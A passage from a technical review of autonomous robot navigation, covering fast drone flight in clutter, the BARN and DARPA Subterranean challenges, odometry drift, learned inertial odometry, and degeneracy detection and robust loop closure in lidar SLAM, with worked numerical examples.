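A simulated test with a single 1.5-metre-thick pole six metres ahead helps separate these two delays. With perfect depth data, every method avoided the pole at speeds up to 5 m/s. With stereo depth, FastPlanner failed completely at 5 m/s and above, while the policy lost 10 per cent of its success rate at 10 m/s and nothing at lower speeds. At 5 m/s, then, filtering noisy data did more harm than the computing time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FastPlanner, though, because its developers had demonstrated it only up to 3 m/s.

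In real forests and on snowy slopes, the policy did not crash at average speeds of 3 and 5 m/s. It completed eight of ten runs at 7 m/s and 60 per cent of runs at 10 m/s. Most failures at 10 m/s happened near openings less than a metre wide.

Both approaches have since become faster. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy by differentiable simulation, which computes how each change to the network would alter the simulated flight. The policy reached 20 m/s in a real forest. Among conventional systems, *HEPP* (2025) keeps perception and planning separate and reports forest flights above 11 m/s, and an online trajectory planner in *LOONG* (2026) reached a peak of 18.1 m/s. The HEPP and LOONG flights show that if separating mapping from planning fundamentally limits speed, as Loquercio and colleagues argued, the limit is well above the speeds of the planners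 they tested.

The speeds are hard to compare. The flight in *LOONG* covered 20 metres in 2.1 seconds, an average of 9.5 m/s, which is about half its peak. Obstacle density matters at least as much as the difference between peak and average speed. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reports that a learned policy with a commanded maximum of 10 m/s crossed a forest with 0.1 obstacles per square metre. At about one obstacle per square metre, it peaked at 5 m/s in the more open areas and averaged around 3 m/s in the densest ones. A lidar-based policy in *TransNav* (2026) also slowed down as density rose, as the stopping-distance limit implies it should.

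*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its policy's ability to stay agile in heavier clutter, without relying on slowing down for safety, as a strength. The policy averaged 7 m/s over 35 metres of forest, but the team had trained it at a reduced obstacle density for that flight. In simulation with dense moving obstacles, it succeeded in 64 of 100 trials. A fairer comparison would vary density and speed together, as *MAD* (2026) does for four planners in simulation.

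Clutter can also increase latency. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a system that builds no map and computes distances to obstacles from its last five depth images. Its median processing time rose from 15 milliseconds among bare trunks to 34 among bushes and fine branches, and the share of measurements that missed the camera's 67-millisecond deadline rose from 0.8 to 6 per cent. After each miss, the drone continued on its previous plan.

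All ten flights in that study reached the goal without a collision, at a median speed of 2.5 m/s. This is encouraging, but with only ten flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The boreal forest study is a useful comparison because it reported its failures. The original version of its system completed 10 of 15 flights at a target speed of 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, all three attempts failed within 20 metres because the planned route kept changing, and the team stopped to protect the hardware.

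### The BARN challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) challenge is a common test for ground robots. Every team uses the same wheeled robot, with a 2D lidar and a top speed of 2 m/s. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth edition, which ended with physical finals in Vienna in June 2026.

The qualifying round runs each team's software ten times in each of 50 unseen simulated courses. A run that collides or misses the goal scores zero. A successful run scores

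$$s = \frac{OT}{\mathrm{clip}(AT,\ 2\,OT,\ 8\,OT)},$$

where $AT$ is the actual time, $OT$ is the time the shortest path would take at top speed, and the clip function keeps $AT$ between the two limits. On a ten-metre path $OT$ is five seconds, so a robot that finishes within ten seconds scores 0.5, the maximum, and one that takes twenty scores 0.25.

The finals used courses built from cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. On each of three courses, a team made one attempt without tuning and then up to five timed runs, and the best three timed runs counted.

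| Team | Simulation score | Official result in finals | Successes in all 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7/9 | 7 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5/9 | 7 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3/9 | 3 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0/9 | 0 |

Simulation scores are a poor guide to performance on the physical courses. Since no run can score more than 0.5, IN2BOT must have succeeded in at least 99.5 per cent of its simulated runs, and UFAM + INDT in at least 96 per cent. On the physical courses, IN2BOT completed 39 per cent of its attempts and UFAM + INDT completed none. The BARN Challenge (2026) leaderboard lists the 2025 physical winner with a simulation score of only 0.3558.

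The final ranking is also less clear than it looks. EW-Glab had as many successes as IN2BOT and was faster, but five of its successes came on one course, where only three could count. On the third course, wireless interference kept the team from connecting to its robot for most of the session.

All the finalists used classical methods without machine learning, for the second year running. IN2BOT's software, for instance, plans a route, sorts lidar readings by direction to find gaps, and slows down before sharp turns. Xiao and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to how easily engineers can tune classical systems. Easy tuning is a big advantage in a contest with a tuning session, and only one of the 12 untuned attempts succeeded. The results are weaker evidence of which approach would do best in a building where nobody has time to adjust the settings.

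### Legged robots with faulty perception

BARN counts every contact as a failure, but a legged robot at walking pace can often survive a bump and learn from it. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) deals with obstacles and pits that are missing from the robot's map, such as transparent objects and covered holes. A robot with a classical planner gets stuck at a glass door because its map shows free space there and the planner keeps sending it forward.

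The team used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, to train a robot to react to and recover from such failures. With near-perfect perception, the policy performed about as well as a conventional planner, and with heavily corrupted perception it did far better. It also worked on a real four-legged robot, an ANYmal-C, that was completely blind to obstacles.

A robot in this position has to rely on other evidence, such as a difference between the movement it commands and the movement it achieves. This works better for a glass door than for a pit, because the robot may already be falling when it detects the difference. It is also of little use to a fast drone, because impact energy grows with the square of speed. A collision at 5 m/s has 100 times the energy of one at 0.5 m/s.

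## Places without a map

"Unmapped" covers three situations, each of which causes a different fault. In a newly collapsed mine, there is no map, so the robot has to build one as it goes, and its position estimate drifts. In a warehouse where staff moved the shelves last night, the map is outdated, and the robot may plan a route through a shelf. If someone switches off a robot in a well-mapped hospital, wheels it to another floor and switches it on again, the map is still good, but the robot has no starting position on it. Roboticists call this the kidnapped-robot problem.

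### Drift and one-way tunnels

Small errors in odometry add up to drift. Heading errors contribute the most because each one affects the position estimate over all the distance the robot has yet to travel.

Suppose a robot drives one kilometre in steps of one metre, with a random error of 1 cm in the length of each step and 0.01 degrees in its direction. The length errors partly cancel and typically add up to $1\text{ cm}\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3 metres. The typical sideways error is

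$$\sigma_\theta\, s\,\sqrt{n^3/3} \approx 3.2 \text{ metres},$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the heading error per step in radians, $s$ is the step length and $n$ is the number of steps.

A robot driving one way down a long tunnel never revisits a place, so no loop closure can correct its drift. Driving back to the entrance allows a loop closure, but this cannot correct a constant scale error. If the odometry reads 0.5 per cent too long in a 1,000-metre tunnel, the robot records 1,005 metres each way. The errors cancel at the entrance, leaving no discrepancy to correct, but an object at the far end is still five metres out of place on the map. Random length errors do produce a discrepancy at the entrance, but spreading the correction evenly over the route reduces the typical error at the far end by only about 30 per cent.

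*Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments* (Ebadi, Bernreiter and colleagues, 2022) puts the drift of modern lidar-based odometry at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, or one to five metres per kilometre. It also describes a 2.2-kilometre run through a university building and a parking garage that ended with a position error of 0.31 metres after loop closures, though the error midway may have been larger, as in the tunnel.

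### The Subterranean Challenge

The main field test of robots without maps was the Subterranean Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021 at a cost of $82 million. Teams sent robots into underground courses they had never seen to find targets such as backpacks, phones, gas-filled rooms and mannequins representing survivors.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of the final. A team earned one point for identifying an object's type and reporting its location within five metres of the surveyed position. Each team had 60 minutes and 45 reports to find 40 objects, and only one person could direct the robots. DARPA fixed the coordinate system at the entrance, so a starting heading error of 0.3 degrees would use up the whole five-metre tolerance after one kilometre.

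Earlier rounds took place in a research coal mine in 2019 and a never-commissioned nuclear power plant in 2020. The pandemic moved the cave round into simulation. The final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, combined all three kinds of environment. Communications of the ACM lists fog, muddy rails, rock falls and stairs among the obstacles in the final and notes that they were especially hard for wheeled robots.

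DARPA (2021) gives the final scores for the eight teams with physical robots. Four of these teams also entered a separate competition in simulation.

| Team | Physical robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | – |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | – |
| MARBLE | 18 | 30 |
| Explorer | 17 | – |
| CoSTAR | 13 | – |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | 215 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | 212 |
| Robotika | 2 | 135 |

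DARPA broke the tie in favour of CERBERUS because it had scored its last point earlier in its hour-long run than CSIRO Data61, which scored its last with 25 seconds left. The simulation scores cover several virtual courses, so only the rankings can be compared between the simulated and physical competitions. As in the BARN challenge, simulation results were a poor predictor of physical performance. Of the four teams that entered both competitions, MARBLE did best with physical robots and worst in simulation.

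### What failed underground

Position error was not the main reason that even the best teams found only 23 of the 40 objects. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) accounts for every object in CSIRO Data61's run. The robots never passed nine of the objects, passed three without detecting them, and detected five without earning a point. One of those five detections did not reach the base station in time. The other four were of phones or gas, and the signal readings were too sparse or vague to locate them.

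Most of CSIRO Data61's robots broke down or got stuck. One legged robot fell after 22 minutes, a tracked robot came off its track on a mine rail after about 28, and a second legged robot fell after about 40. That left one working ground robot. The supervisor also had to sort through 203 object reports, of which 174 were false.

CERBERUS had a similar problem with workload. The team had set its carbon dioxide alarm to half the official threshold, and one robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to check these while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33.

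CoSTAR had won the power-plant round but came fifth in the final. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that locomotion faults kept the team's robots from deploying normally in the scored run. The team attributes its deployment problems to insufficient hardware integration, after pandemic restrictions kept it away from its laboratory and robots.

The maps were often very good. DARPA measured the share of points in each team's map that lay more than one metre from the agency's survey. Ebadi and colleagues report that the two best results were less than 1 per cent, for CSIRO Data61, and 6 per cent, for Explorer, which nevertheless came fourth on points. CSIRO Data61 used very few loop closures. One robot's final map, which combined data from the whole team, had only three. Kottege and colleagues conclude that their odometry was accurate enough at this scale to do without place recognition,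 but they leave open whether this would hold for larger sites and longer missions.

CERBERUS relied more than planned on its robots' own position estimates. Their mean errors ranged from 0.22 to 1.81 metres on routes of 240 to 687 metres, well within the tolerance. A central server was supposed to reduce these errors by merging the robots' maps, mainly through visual loop closures. During the run, however, a white corridor without visible texture produced false matches that distorted the merged map, and the server became too slow to rely on. When the team reprocessed the recordings afterwards, the server reduced the mean errors to between 0.20 and 0.36 metres.

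DARPA had also installed barriers that closed behind passing robots, so even new maps went out of date. One CERBERUS robot tried to retrace its route, met a closed barrier and stayed there for the rest of the hour, because only the supervisor could cancel the manoeuvre and the robot was out of radio range. Tranzatto and colleagues add that the barriers made it harder to align new lidar scans with earlier ones, so an outdated map can affect localisation as well as route planning.

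Ebadi and colleagues consider underground SLAM solved only with qualifications about the environment, scale, sensors, tuning and computing power. Falls and collisions were a common cause of localisation failure. Tuning was also difficult, because a narrow corridor requires a detailed point cloud, but the same detail in a large cave overloads the computer. Explorer therefore switched automatically among three levels of detail according to the size of the space.

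### Learned inertial odometry

When other sensors fail, Zhao and colleagues use learned inertial odometry, in which a neural network estimates displacement or speed directly from a short window of IMU readings. Errors still add up from one window to the next, but they are not integrated twice.

For example, if a robot moves at 1 m/s and the network overestimates its speed by 5 per cent, its position estimate is off by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds and 15 metres after five minutes. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² would cause errors of 4.5 and 450 metres over the same periods.

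An ideal IMU gives the same readings at rest as at any constant velocity, so the network that Zhao and colleagues trained has to infer speed from side effects such as the rhythm of a gait or the vibration of wheels. These differ between machines, which would explain why the network performs poorly on unfamiliar motion. Its reliance on side effects may also explain why it helped a legged robot much more than a drone, which has no gait.

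A drone's rotor thrust can supply some of the missing information. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) describes a network that receives half a second of thrust and gyroscope data, sampled 100 times per second, and predicts how far the drone has moved. An earlier version first rotated the data into a fixed world frame, using the true orientation in training but an estimate in flight, so a heading error changed the network's input. The new version keeps the data in the drone's own frame. It still needs the direction of gravity, which depends only on the drone's tilt.

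Developers can also try to cover many machines with one model, as Zhao's group does with TartanIMU. *FDIO* (2025) cites TartanIMU as a "light foundation model" for inertial positioning. A foundation model is a network trained once on broad data and then adapted to particular uses.

### Staged recovery in Super Odometry

Zhao and colleagues developed Super Odometry out of Explorer's work in the Subterranean Challenge. Its first version predicts motion from the IMU and sends the prediction to separate lidar and camera estimators, which correct it. Ebadi and colleagues credit this design with a low failure rate, because the IMU does not depend on the surroundings and any working estimator can still correct the prediction.

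The current version responds to degraded data in stages, which saves computing power while conditions are good. Lindahl describes quick, light adjustments for small disturbances and more computationally demanding tools for severe ones. The scheme includes both the reweighting of covered sensors and the learned inertial network.

The developers have tested the system over more than 200 kilometres on flying, wheeled, legged and handheld platforms. The legged robot walked almost three kilometres in 46 minutes, and the system handled 13 difficult scenarios along the way without a failure. On most of such a route, though, a camera or lidar can still help. With the IMU alone, a 5 per cent speed error over the same distance would put the robot about 150 metres off. The inertial stage can guide a robot through a smoky corridor, but the robot still needs an outside reference in a long tunnel.

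### Finding the starting point on a map

In the kidnapped-robot problem, the robot has a map but doesn't know where it is on it. Ordinary scan alignment starts from a rough guess of the robot's position and refines it. If the guess is on the wrong floor, the software may match the scan to the most similar wall on that floor.

Monte Carlo localisation spreads many candidate positions over the map instead of relying on one guess. It scores each candidate by how well that position predicts the sensor readings, and gradually drops the unlikely ones. In a building with two corridors that look alike, candidates remain in both until the robot reaches a feature that only one corridor has.

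Locating a robot on a large site means searching many candidate positions, so researchers at Miguel Hernández University of Elche divide the search into two steps, Tech Briefs reports. The robot first uses large structures such as buildings to identify its approximate area, then compares local details that a neural network has learned to extract from the lidar data. In tests over several months on the university's campus, the researchers found that this method estimated position more accurately than conventional methods, with less variation over time. The article gives no error figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

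CSIRO Data61 avoided most of this problem by starting all its robots in the same area and restarting any robot that failed to match its map to the others'. This works at an entrance, but not for a robot that reboots after a fall deep inside a mine.

### Driving off-road

An off-road robot may locate itself accurately and still be unable to tell whether it can cross the ground ahead. DARPA's Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR) programme addressed this problem from 2004 to 2008. Robots in an earlier DARPA programme had detected obstacles only at short range and had often driven into dead ends.

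Eight teams received identical robots weighing about 100 kilograms, with two pairs of stereo cameras and a top speed of about 1.3 m/s. Roughly once a month, a government group ran the teams' software on courses the teams had not seen and compared it with a fixed baseline program. To reach the second phase, a team had to be at least 10 per cent faster than the baseline, and all eight were. By the end of the programme, average speeds had tripled and useful vision extended up to 100 metres.

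Stereo depth alone is not accurate enough at that range, because its error grows with the square of distance. With a focal length of 500 pixels, cameras 12 centimetres apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 10 centimetres at five metres but almost four metres at thirty. The LAGR teams extended the range mainly by analysing colour and texture. A classifier can use the nearby area that stereo has measured to learn what safe ground looks like, then look for the same appearance farther away. The classifier will make mistakes when the light changes or when grass hides a ditch.

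Some LAGR teams also let a person teach the robot by remote control, for example to drive over dead weeds but avoid bushes. Newer methods can take their training labels from the robot's own driving. The robot records vibration and wheel slip on each patch of ground, and a network learns to predict them from camera images of that patch. The training data lack examples of the most dangerous ground, because the robot should never drive over it.

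Learned estimates were already useful in the Subterranean Challenge, where CERBERUS's legged robots used a learned cost of movement to plan their steps. Tranzatto and colleagues report that the robots walked around high rails when they could and otherwise turned to step over them straight on.

Kottege and colleagues found that software could assess nearby terrain better than a remote operator. Their tracked robots rolled over several times in cave tests, mostly after an operator had forced them into places where the software would not drive them. The operator was still useful for choosing where to explore next. The software often could not determine whether an opening was passable until the robot tried it.

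### Prior maps in automated driving

Developers of automated cars can survey most roads in advance and map features such as lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. Whether a car should depend on such a map is disputed.

One argument for prior maps is that they cover places the sensors cannot yet see. A car travelling at 30 m/s, with a latency of half a second and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², needs 105 metres to stop. If a bend hides a junction 60 metres ahead, a map lets the car slow down in time. A car without a map can also be safe if it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, but it will slow down for many bends with no junction behind them.

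Maps also help a car determine its lateral position. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, much less than the five-metre tolerance in the Subterranean Challenge. The car can steer by visible lane markings without knowing its global position, but when snow covers them, a map that includes buildings and signposts becomes much more useful.

The most obvious argument against prior maps is that roads change. Suppose each junction changes once every two years on average, and a survey vehicle passes every 30 days. About 2 per cent of the mapped junctions are then out of date at any time, so a journey through 50 junctions will meet one on average. If ordinary cars in the fleet report changes and one passes each junction every day, the share falls to about 0.07 per cent. Fleet reporting therefore works well on busy city streets but poorly on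 quiet rural roads, where daily passes are unlikely and surveys cost more per journey.

Critics can also argue that the map is unnecessary, because the software must be able to handle a changed road without it. Defenders can reply that a second source of information is useful even when the first is good enough on its own, because the car can slow down when the two disagree. Roadworks weaken this reply, because they can make the map wrong in the same place where temporary markings cause camera errors. The benefit also depends on how the software resolves disagreements. If it follows the map, the car may drive into a new barrier, and if it always follows the cameras, the map can't correct their mistakes.

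## Featureless and look-alike places

A robot can lose track of its position even when all its sensors work and no smoke blocks their data. In a long, smooth corridor, lidar measures the distance to the side walls to within a few centimetres, but not how far along the corridor the robot is. This is called degeneracy, where even precise measurements leave some direction of motion undetermined. In a building with two identical corridors, the data may fix the robot's position in every direction but put it in the wrong corridor. This is called perceptual aliasing, where different places produce nearly the same sensor data.

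Software can detect degeneracy from the geometry of its own measurements. Aliasing is harder to detect because the measurements fit the wrong place well.

### The undetermined direction in a corridor

Lidar odometry usually aligns scans with the iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm. ICP matches each point in the new scan to the nearest surface on the map, then finds the small shift and rotation that best fit the points to those surfaces. It repeats both steps until the position stops changing. In the common point-to-plane version, the error of each match is the distance from the point to the surface along the surface normal $n$, a unit vector perpendicular to the surface.

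Shifting the scan by a small vector $t$ changes that distance by $n^\top t$. Over all matches, the squared changes add up to

$$\sum_i (n_i^\top t)^2 = t^\top H\, t, \qquad H = \sum_i n_i n_i^\top.$$

Suppose the corridor runs along the $x$ axis and the scan has 1,000 points on the side walls, with normals $(0, \pm 1, 0)$, and 800 on the floor and ceiling, with normals $(0, 0, \pm 1)$. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1000 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 800 \end{pmatrix}.$$

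The eigenvalue along the corridor is zero, so sliding the scan forward does not change the error. If another 40 points hit an end wall, this eigenvalue rises to 40. These few points can be enough to estimate the position accurately. If each has an independent range error of 2 cm, the standard deviation of the estimated position along the corridor is $2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.3 cm.

The full matrix is six by six because it also includes rotations. A round tunnel leaves two motions undetermined, sliding along its axis and rotating about it. Open, flat ground leaves three: two horizontal shifts and turning on the spot.

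With real data the smallest eigenvalue is rarely exactly zero. If noise typically tilts the estimated normals by 3 degrees along the corridor, the 1,800 points on the walls, floor and ceiling contribute about $1800 \times \sin^2 3° \approx 5$ to it. ICP then returns a position along the corridor, but noise and the initial guess determine it. In *Degenerate in Whose Frame?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aligned scans taken about one second apart in tunnels and corridors, starting from a guess of no motion. The sensor had moved a median of 0.85 metres, but the alignment showed only 0.03 metres.

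### The eigenvalue test

The standard test for degeneracy comes from Zhang, Kaess and Singh (2016), in *On Degeneracy of Optimization-based State Estimation Problems*. They add one constraint that passes through the solution, then shift it by a distance $\delta$. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the solution moves by $\delta/(\lambda+1)$, which is the whole distance if $\lambda$ is zero and 1 per cent of it if $\lambda$ is 99. A small eigenvalue therefore means that one bad measurement can move the estimate a long way.

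The software compares each eigenvalue with a threshold. Directions below the threshold are weak, and the software replaces the alignment result in those directions with a prediction, for example from wheel odometry. With unit eigenvectors $v_i$, the combined motion is

$$x = \sum_{\text{weak}} v_i v_i^\top x_{\text{prediction}} + \sum_{\text{strong}} v_i v_i^\top x_{\text{alignment}}.$$

For example, lidar alignment in the corridor may give a movement of 0.1 metres forward and 0.03 metres to the left, while the wheels give 1.0 metre forward and none sideways. The software combines the wheels' forward estimate with the lidar's sideways estimate.

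To test this, a person carried a camera and a lidar for 538 metres through a building, up stairs and along a trail. The camera data were degenerate at two places on the route, and the lidar data at two others. Without the projection, the estimated path jumped. Adding a motion prediction in every direction removed the jumps but caused about three times as much drift as the projection. With the projection, the final error was 0.71 per cent of the distance, or about 3.8 metres.

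The test also works for cameras. In one corner, the visible features lay along a vertical line, so visual odometry had almost no information about sideways motion, and the estimated path jumped left.

Some systems instead use the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *DAMM-LOAM* (2025) contrasts this single measure for all six motions with tests of each eigenvalue. The ratio does not show which direction is weak. Zhang, Kaess and Singh also object that it depends on the strong directions. In their corridor test, the largest eigenvalue fell in the same corners as the smallest, so the ratio partly hid the degeneracy.

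### Why fixed thresholds fail across sites

Zhang, Kaess and Singh chose their threshold from one recording that contained both good and degenerate scenes, setting it midway between the two groups of eigenvalues. This threshold may not suit another sensor, because the eigenvalues grow with the number of points. In the corridor example, a threshold of 20 separates the bare corridor, with an eigenvalue of about 5, from the corridor with an end wall, with an eigenvalue of about 45. A lidar that records eight times as many points raises the bare corridor's eigenvalue to about 39, which is above the threshold.

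*X-ICP* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in an abandoned Swiss mine. With a threshold of 120, the eigenvalue test failed to detect the degenerate tunnel when a 128-beam lidar replaced the 16-beam one, although the denser data still improved the position estimate. In a city park, the team raised the threshold to 200 to get a better map.

Rotations and shifts also have different units. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the rotation terms by 10,000 and leaves the shift terms unchanged, so a single threshold for both has no consistent meaning.

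The result can depend on which point of the robot the software uses as its origin. In a round tunnel, one of the undetermined motions is a pure rotation if the origin lies on the tunnel's axis, but a rotation combined with a sideways shift if the origin lies a metre off it. Software that reports a yes or no for each of six motions will therefore give different answers for the same tunnel. *Degenerate in Whose Frame?* compared the lidar and vehicle-body origins for the robots in four public recordings. Switching between them changed the overall verdict on only 0.8 per cent of scan pairs, but it changed the position correction by more than a millimetre on 48 per cent of them, and in one case by 0.85 metres.

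The proposed remedy is to divide by the total movement of the points. If a small motion of the robot moves point $i$ by $\delta p_i$, the new measure is

$$\frac{\sum_i (n_i^\top \delta p_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert \delta p_i \rVert^2}.$$

This is the share of the squared movement detectable from the distances to the surfaces. For a forward shift in the corridor example, it is 0.3 per cent without the end wall and 2.4 per cent with it. Neither figure changes if the lidar records eight times as many points.

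In simulated corridors, the new measure gave the correct number of undetermined directions for all nine combinations of noise and point spacing with thresholds between about 0.5 and 8 per cent. No other measure tested had a single threshold that worked for all nine. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied thresholds from one real recording to another, the new measure's decisions never changed, whereas agreement for raw eigenvalues fell to 17 per cent in the worst case. This shows that the decisions are consistent, but not that they are correct. The study also did not measure how position error accumulates over a route.

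### Partial information and X-ICP

A binary test wastes information when a few points constrain motion in an otherwise weak direction, so X-ICP adds a third category for partly determined directions. For each principal direction $v$, it gives every match a score between 0 and 1. For a shift, the score is $|n^\top v|$, where $n$ is the surface normal, and rotations have a similar score. X-ICP ignores scores below 0.17, which come from normals more than 80 degrees from $v$. This removes most of the false information from slightly tilted wall normals.

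The software adds up the remaining scores, and separately adds up only the strong ones, which come from normals within 45 degrees of $v$. A direction is fully determined if the first sum reaches 250 or the second reaches 180, and partly determined if the first reaches 180 or the second reaches 35. Otherwise, it is undetermined.

In the example, a normal with a 3-degree tilt scores 0.05, so X-ICP discards it. The 40 points on the end wall score 1 each, which makes the forward direction partly determined. X-ICP estimates the forward movement from only the most informative matches and constrains the full alignment to that value. If the direction were undetermined, X-ICP would keep the initial guess for the forward movement. It applies these constraints in each ICP iteration, whereas a projection after the alignment may come too late if noise has already pushed the solution far off.

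Tuna and colleagues compared X-ICP with the eigenvalue test and with the method from *Degeneracy-aware factors with applications to underwater SLAM* (Hinduja, Ho and Kaess, 2019), which updates its threshold at each iteration. A legged robot with the 16-beam lidar walked 522 metres through the mine. Its feet slipped on rocks and rails, which made the initial guess from leg odometry less accurate.

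| Method | Mean position error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| X-ICP | 2.45 m | 0.27 m |
| X-ICP without the partial category | 2.68 m | 5.34 m |
| Eigenvalue test | 3.73 m | 6.37 m |
| Hinduja and colleagues | 8.16 m | 24.17 m |

The final error overstates X-ICP's advantage over the eigenvalue test across the whole route. X-ICP's final error was about a twenty-fourth of the eigenvalue test's, but its mean error was about two-thirds. The partial category reduced the mean error by only 9 per cent, and not all of that may be due to the category, because the simpler version also differed in classifying directions only once per alignment.

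X-ICP also needs some tuning. For the noisier 128-beam lidar, the team discarded normals more than 60 degrees from $v$, rather than 80. The other thresholds worked unchanged at all their sites, but they depend on sums over points, so a much denser or sparser lidar could need different ones.

### Later tests and outside information

Later methods try to replace hand-set thresholds with a model of the noise or with a direct trial. In *Probabilistic Degeneracy Detection for Point-to-Plane Error Minimization*, Hatleskog and Alexis (2024) calculate how noise in the points and normals affects the matrix, then estimate the probability that each direction is degenerate. They take the noise parameters from the lidar's datasheet. Their software smoothly reduces updates in doubtful directions instead of switching them off, and they report better results than earlier methods in four real-world experiments.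 Zhao's SuperLoc also avoids an on-off decision by weighting each of the six motions by how well the scan determines it.

An eigenvalue calculation keeps the matches between points and surfaces fixed, but in a real alignment they change as the scan moves. *LiLi* (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl, 2026) accounts for this by running the alignment again. After finding a position, it moves and rotates the scan just far enough for a typical point to match a different neighbour, then realigns it. The scan returns to its original position in well-determined directions but stays displaced in degenerate ones. *LiLi* repeats this for three combined shifts and rotations, and the remaining displacements show which motions are degenerate, including those that mix shifting with turning.

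The team drove a wheeled robot through a curved tunnel and measured its true position with a surveying instrument. Wheel odometry filled in the weak directions for both *LiLi* and the eigenvalue test, so the comparison tests how well each method detected them. On a single 260-metre pass, the error was 0.290 metres with *LiLi* and 0.370 metres with the eigenvalue test. On a 430-metre round trip, *LiLi* had an error of 0.536 metres. The eigenvalue test missed the degeneracy at the cluttered entrance, which corrupted the map, and localisation failed. These results come from two runs in one tunnel. The repeated alignments take time, and the system runs at 10 Hz, which the team thinks may be too slow for fast robots.

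None of these tests supplies the missing information, but a robot can get it from its wheels, legs, camera or IMU. *ALIVE-LIO* (2026), for instance, combines X-ICP's detection with a learned inertial speed estimate. Like radar, some lidars measure the speed of each point, so a point on a side wall ahead of the robot gives information about forward motion even if the wall is perfectly smooth.

*Informed, Constrained, Aligned* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2024), a field comparison, found that constraining the alignment itself is necessary when the robot has no reliable outside estimate. Soft constraints, which penalise movement in a weak direction without forbidding it, sometimes did better in complex cases but required tuning. Ignoring the whole scan is reasonable only for short periods, because it also discards what the scan does show about other directions.

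### What one false loop closure does

An eigenvalue describes how well the data fit near the current solution, so it can't be used to detect an equally good fit elsewhere. In a tunnel with identical steel ribs two metres apart, the rib faces point along the tunnel, so the forward eigenvalue is large. But if the scan shifts forward by two metres, each rib lines up with the next one and the fit is just as good. Hulchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method may report degeneracy incorrectly in highly repetitive places.

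Aliasing can do the most damage through loop closures. Suppose a robot drives 50 metres down a corridor, and odometry measures this distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. At the far end, the software mistakes a door for the one at the start and adds a loop closure with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The inverse variances are 4 for the odometry and 100 for the closure, so least squares estimates the distance as

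$$\frac{4 \times 50 + 100 \times 0}{104} \approx 1.9 \text{ metres}.$$

One false match shrank a 50-metre corridor to less than two metres on the map, and the error carried over into every later position. False matches similarly distorted CERBERUS's merged map.

This closure is easy to reject because it disagrees with the odometry by about 98 standard deviations. After a kilometre of driving, drift can exceed three metres, so a closure on a look-alike door three metres away is much harder to reject.

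Degeneracy can cause errors even when the robot correctly recognises a place. In a featureless corridor, for example, the scans still don't determine the robot's position along the corridor. Hinduja and colleagues' method therefore lets a loop closure make corrections only in well-determined directions. They tested it on underwater sonar maps, where it also rejected poor closures that would have damaged the map.

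### Limiting the influence of false matches

Suppose ten measurements estimate a robot's position along a corridor. Nine give 0 metres, and a false match gives 50. Ordinary least squares returns the average, 5 metres, which matches none of the measurements. A truncated loss limits how much any one measurement can add to the total error. If the squared error stops growing once the error reaches 3 metres, each measurement adds at most 9. The total is then 9 for an estimate of 0 metres, 81 for 50 and 90 for 5, so 0 is the best estimate.

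The solver may not find that answer, though. If it starts at the average of 5 metres, it is more than three metres from every measurement, so all ten costs are at their maximum. A small step in either direction doesn't change the total cost, and the solver stays at 5 metres.

Graduated non-convexity avoids this trap by starting with a smoother loss and gradually changing it into the truncated one. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) describes a version that needs no initial guess. Each round first solves a weighted least-squares problem, then calculates new weights directly from the residuals. For the truncated loss, the weight of a measurement with residual $r$ and cut-off $c$ is

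$$w = \frac{c}{|r|}\sqrt{\mu(\mu+1)} - \mu,$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The parameter $\mu$ starts near zero, so most measurements initially get intermediate weights. As $\mu$ grows, the weights approach a sharp choice between keeping and discarding each measurement.

In the example, the first solution is 5 metres, so the nine correct measurements have residuals of 5 metres and the false one has a residual of 45 metres. With a starting $\mu$ of 0.0022, each correct measurement gets about 28 times the weight of the false one, and the next solution is 0.2 metres. If $\mu$ then increases by 40 per cent per round, the false measurement's weight falls to zero after two more rounds and the solution becomes 0 metres. The method works well here, but it does not guarantee the best answer in every problem.

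Switchable constraints give each loop closure a variable $s$ between 0 and 1, which the solver estimates along with the trajectory. If $r$ is the closure's residual in standard deviations, its cost is

$$s^2r^2 + \phi(1-s)^2,$$

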